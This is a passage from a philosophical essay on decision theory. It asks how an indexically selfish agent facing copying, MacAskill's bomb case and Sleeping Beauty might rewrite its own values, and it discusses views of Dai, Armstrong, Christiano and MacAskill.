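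Dai also mentions that we might keep our "irrational" way of deciding because we value not having one that is too alien. An egoist with this value would count losing its familiar way of deciding as part of the cost in premise 3. If it would give up more than half a unit to avoid that loss, it would leave the chooser unchanged in Dai's original case.

### When both copies choose

Now suppose both copies get the choice, and neither knows what the other has done. Each may keep 1 unit or give the other 2. If both give, they get 2 units each, and if both keep, they get 1 each. If only one keeps, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

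| | Pleasure for each copy | Worth to the egoist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| One gives, one keeps | 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
| Both keep | 1 and 1 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other copy does, a selfish copy gets 1 unit more by keeping, so two selfish copies would both keep. The egoist could prevent this by making them care about the weighted sum. Giving would then add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to that sum and keeping would add only 0.5, so each copy would give, regardless of what it expected the other to do.

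But the copies may not need new values. They have the same brain and face the same problem, so each may take its own choice as good evidence of what the other will do. Let r be the probability that the other copy does the same as I do. In units of my own pleasure,

- giving is worth r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r
- keeping is worth r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r

Giving is better when r is above 0.75. Two copies who woke up a minute ago in identical rooms could easily be that similar, though perhaps not after living in different cities for a year. A causal decision theorist will reject this calculation and keep the 1 unit.

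Armstrong describes how such cooperation can sustain itself. He defines a "linking" as any restriction on the pairs of decisions that two agents can reach, and calls it self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. If both copies believe that they will decide alike, each expects 2 units from giving and 1 from keeping, so both give and the belief comes true. If both believe that they will decide differently, each expects 3 from keeping and 0 from giving, so both keep and the belief turns out to be false. In his anthropic decision theory, an agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. He claims only that agents who follow this theory can gain, not that it is ideal.

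He also imagines a magical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with each other. An agent that reasons causally would refuse the brand once the other agents exist, but a common ancestor of the agents would want them all to accept it. Dai's egoist is the common ancestor of its copies. If the copies would otherwise both keep, it would accept a loss of up to 1 unit to make them both give, but it could do this by changing how they reason without changing what they want. If they would both give anyway, it has no reason to accept a loss.

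None of this helps in Dai's original case, because the other copy makes no decision that the chooser's decision could be evidence about. The chooser also knows that it isn't the other copy, and it doesn't care how things go from a position it has ruled out. So it isn't moved by the thought that, if it had been the other copy, a chooser just like itself would have decided whether it got 2 units.

The egoist's choice here depends on whether it knows its role. Suppose the experimenters ask both copies for an instruction before telling either which of them is the chooser, and then follow the chooser's instruction. A copy that thinks the two of them will answer alike, and that it is equally likely to be either, expects 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit from asking for B and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from asking for A. It therefore asks for B, although it is as selfish as before. So another easy option for the egoist is to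 arrange for the chooser to choose before learning its role. Christiano makes a similar observation about transparent boxes. An evidential decision theorist who would be tempted by what is in them can keep her eyes closed, because her preferences would shift with new information. Avoiding information would not help the creature that changes at midnight, because its preferences shift with the passage of time.

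### The bomb

A case in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* led to a discussion about what a selfish agent could turn itself into. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is closely related to Dai's updateless theory. It tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what every copy of its decision procedure will do.

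In MacAskill's case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and no bomb if she predicted you would take Left. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect how anyone treats you.

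Under functional decision theory, you should take Left. If your decision procedure produced "Left", it would have done so in the simulation too, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill finds this recommendation absurd, because you can see the bomb. He thinks that on any acceptable theory, people who are certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the better outcome.

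Dai replied that the right choice depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, then a person who takes Left whenever Left is empty will see a bomb only when the predictor has made her very rare mistake. That person should take Right, and the updateless theory agrees. If the simulation also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are indexically selfish, you might reason that the simulation will end as soon as it chooses, so its choice can't matter to it, whereas the real person will burn if he takes Left, and you would therefore take Right. Dai pointed out that the updateless theory can't give this answer, because it can't represent indexical values and in effect makes people altruistic towards their copies. He thought this was a problem if the theory was meant for humans, but not if it was meant for AIs, since he saw no sense in making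 them selfish.

Another commenter answered that even this selfish person would want to commit himself to Left before opening his eyes. If he commits, he pays nothing and has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning, whereas if he doesn't, he will almost certainly pay $100. Committing is better for him unless he would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid the fire. The commenter thought taking Right only looks correct because he failed to make a commitment that would have been good for him.

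Dai agreed, but said that the person could reply that he had made no commitment and that taking Right was rational given his selfish values. Dai didn't know how to answer this without showing that the values themselves were wrong. The commenter then conceded that taking Right would be rational in that situation. They had agreed that the person had a reason to bind himself earlier, but that because he hadn't, he had no reason to burn.

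MacAskill's own approach allows both judgements. He suggests judging acts and dispositions separately, each by its expected results, so someone may be right to become cooperative even though each act of cooperation is a mistake. He adds that the best disposition depends on the world, since nobody would want to follow functional decision theory where people burned its followers at the stake. By the same standard, Dai's egoist may be right to make the chooser generous, while a chooser it never altered is right to take A.

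In a thread under *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a commenter said that functional decision theory, like every other decision rule, becomes "kind of incoherent" for someone who is indexically selfish. That seems too strong a claim for MacAskill's case. If I give probability s to being the simulation, and care only about what happens to me, then Right has an expected loss of (1 − s) × $100, and Left has an expected harm of (1 − s) times the badness of burning. Right is better unless I'm certain that I am the simulation. The person before and the person after may disagree, but each has a definite answer.

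### Adding up the centres

The commenter in the bomb discussion wondered whether the selfish person might adopt the updateless theory after seeing the bomb. He could give himself a new utility function in which the only copies that matter are those who made no commitment and saw a bomb. This function contains no "I", and he would still take Right if he followed it.

Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but said that such a person would become selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think for a long time before making the change. Until then, the updateless theory would not fit the person's values. Dai also doubted that anyone could make such a commitment binding without technology we don't have.

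The commenter later made a more general proposal. In many simple worlds, an agent with a centred utility function u would prefer to commit itself to the updateless theory with a function u′ that adds up the values of u from each possible centre:

u′(w) = Σ u(w, i)

Here i ranges over the agents that "me" might refer to, and the time is fixed. In Dai's copying case, the value of u′ is 1 + 0 = 1 for A and 0 + 2 = 2 for B, so an agent with this function picks B.

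A plain sum suits the egoist only because the egoist cares equally about both copies. If it gave the chooser a weight of 0.7 and the other copy 0.3, it would value A at 0.7 and B at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. It would want the chooser to take A, but under u′ the chooser would take B, a loss of 0.1. The egoist would do better to multiply each copy's term in the sum by the weight it gives that copy.

The choice of whom to include matters more. If i runs over the two copies, u′ is the concern for both that scored best in the table. If i runs over everyone in the world, u′ counts Bob's pleasure as much as the copies' and is completely impartial. The egoist knows it will not turn out to be Bob, so it has no reason to add a term for him. An agent that had no idea who it was would have to include him, which is why rewinding and freezing lead to such different values.

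Dai's objection to the commenter's first proposal applies to this one too, because the chooser with u′ no longer wants "that I have pleasure" more than it wants the other copy to have pleasure. The egoist before the copying loses nothing it cares about, since the sum reproduces its own ranking, but the chooser, if it could compare, would find that its own pleasure had lost priority.

The commenter also warned that messier worlds are more confusing, because an uncentred function may not distinguish between two agents who will make different decisions. Two duplicates might fit every available description equally well and still act differently because of a random event in one of their brains. The function would then have to treat them alike, and neither duplicate could count on the other to make the same choice.

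### Would Paul pay to keep caring?

In reply to the case of Paul and the bell, Dai asked Christiano whether Paul would alter his brain, if he could, so that each copy kept caring about the other, and whether he should.

Christiano said that he would want to keep caring about his copies even after learning which one he was. He did not particularly want to rewind his values to before earlier changes. He also thought that familiar arguments from decision theory and morality would persuade even unaltered copies to treat each other very well. If so, Paul has less to gain from an alteration than the figures alone imply.

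They then discussed the idea that an agent able to modify itself should adopt a compromise among all the copies that will later split off from it. Dai pointed out that what those copies want depends on how the agent modifies itself. If Paul stops his values from changing, all his copies will want the same things and will have nothing to compromise about. The compromise could instead be among the copies as they would have been if Paul had not modified himself, but Dai asked why those copies' wishes should count.

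Christiano replied that it isn't clear an agent should, in general, give up more than very little to prevent a change in its values, because its relations with its past and future selves are complicated. He thought the case was much clearer when an agent's preferences are about to change at random into one of two others. The agent should then be willing to give something up to have them change into a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead. Suppose a creature values art and joy equally, at 0.5 a unit, but by tomorrow it will care about only one of them, with equal chances. Tomorrow it will be able to make either 1 unit of the one it would then care about or 2 units of the other. If it does nothing, it will make 1 unit, worth 0.5 by its values today. With the mixture, it would make 2 units, worth 1. So it should give up anything up to 0.5 to get the mixture, the same amount that Dai's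 egoist would give up.

In this case and in Paul's, the mixture is what the agent already wants. But for the midnight creature that cares only about art today, a mixture of tomorrow's possible goals would be nearly as bad as any one of them.

### One's copies or everyone?

Armstrong's distinction between selfish and copy-altruistic agents shows that an egoist has to give up her selfishness only towards her copies. A selfish agent wants a chocolate bar for herself, even if an identical copy would otherwise get it. A copy-altruistic agent doesn't mind whether she or her copy gets it, but would still rather have it herself than let Cinderella, who isn't her copy, have it.

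Armstrong tests these attitudes on Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday before a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, she wakes once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose it costs 60p. She gains 40p each time she buys it on tails and loses 60p on heads. Armstrong treats her two awakenings as copies, so a copy-altruistic Beauty who adds up their gains expects 0.5 × 2 × 40p − 0.5 × 60p = 10p, and buys. One who takes the average expects 0.5 × 40p − 0.5 × 60p = −10p, and refuses. In Dai's case, adding and averaging lead to the same choice because there are two copies whatever happens. When the number of copies can vary, an egoist who rewrites itself also has to decide whether to add up their pleasure or average it.

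For selfish Beauties, the answer depends on what they count as "me". Armstrong considers a version of the experiment that creates one woman or two, depending on a coin toss. If a selfish woman identifies with whoever exists when the coin lands heads, provided that person shares her psychology, she will pay up to 50p for the coupon. If she cares only about one particular body, which might not have existed, she will pay up to about 67p. He concludes in a footnote that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents able to change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. The original experiment suggests why. If Beauty on Sunday cares about her later selves' total gain, and they will refuse the coupon at 60p, she expects to lose 10p by leaving their definition unchanged.

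Copy-altruism also raises a problem for premise 4, because the preference "that I or a copy of me get the chocolate" still contains an "I". Sleeping Beauty and Cinderella could both hold it and want different things, so it is indexical. Yet all of Beauty's copies will agree about who should get the chocolate, as long as the original counts as a copy of her copy. The egoist could therefore remove its conflict in Dai's case by widening "me" to "me or a copy of me", without adopting an uncentred preference.

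A supporter of premise 4 might answer that a preference about a named family of copies would be safer than an indexical one. If Beauty had the indexical preference and woke up thinking she was probably Cinderella, she would give the chocolate to Cinderella, and her Sunday self would regret it. But names and descriptions can fail too, for instance if a stranger comes to fit the description. The advantage seems small, and it would not always settle what the egoist should become.

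With either version, the egoist has no reason to start caring about Bob. It has a reason to make the chooser generous because it now cares about both copies and can act before they separate. No single agent ever cared about both Ann and Bob and could decide what they would want. Ann might cooperate with Bob, as the two copies did with each other, if their choices are closely enough correlated, but she need not care about him to do so. She may also come to think on moral grounds that his pleasure matters as much as hers. If she already gives Bob a tenth of the weight she gives each of her future copies, then by her present ranking she should have them give him that same weight.
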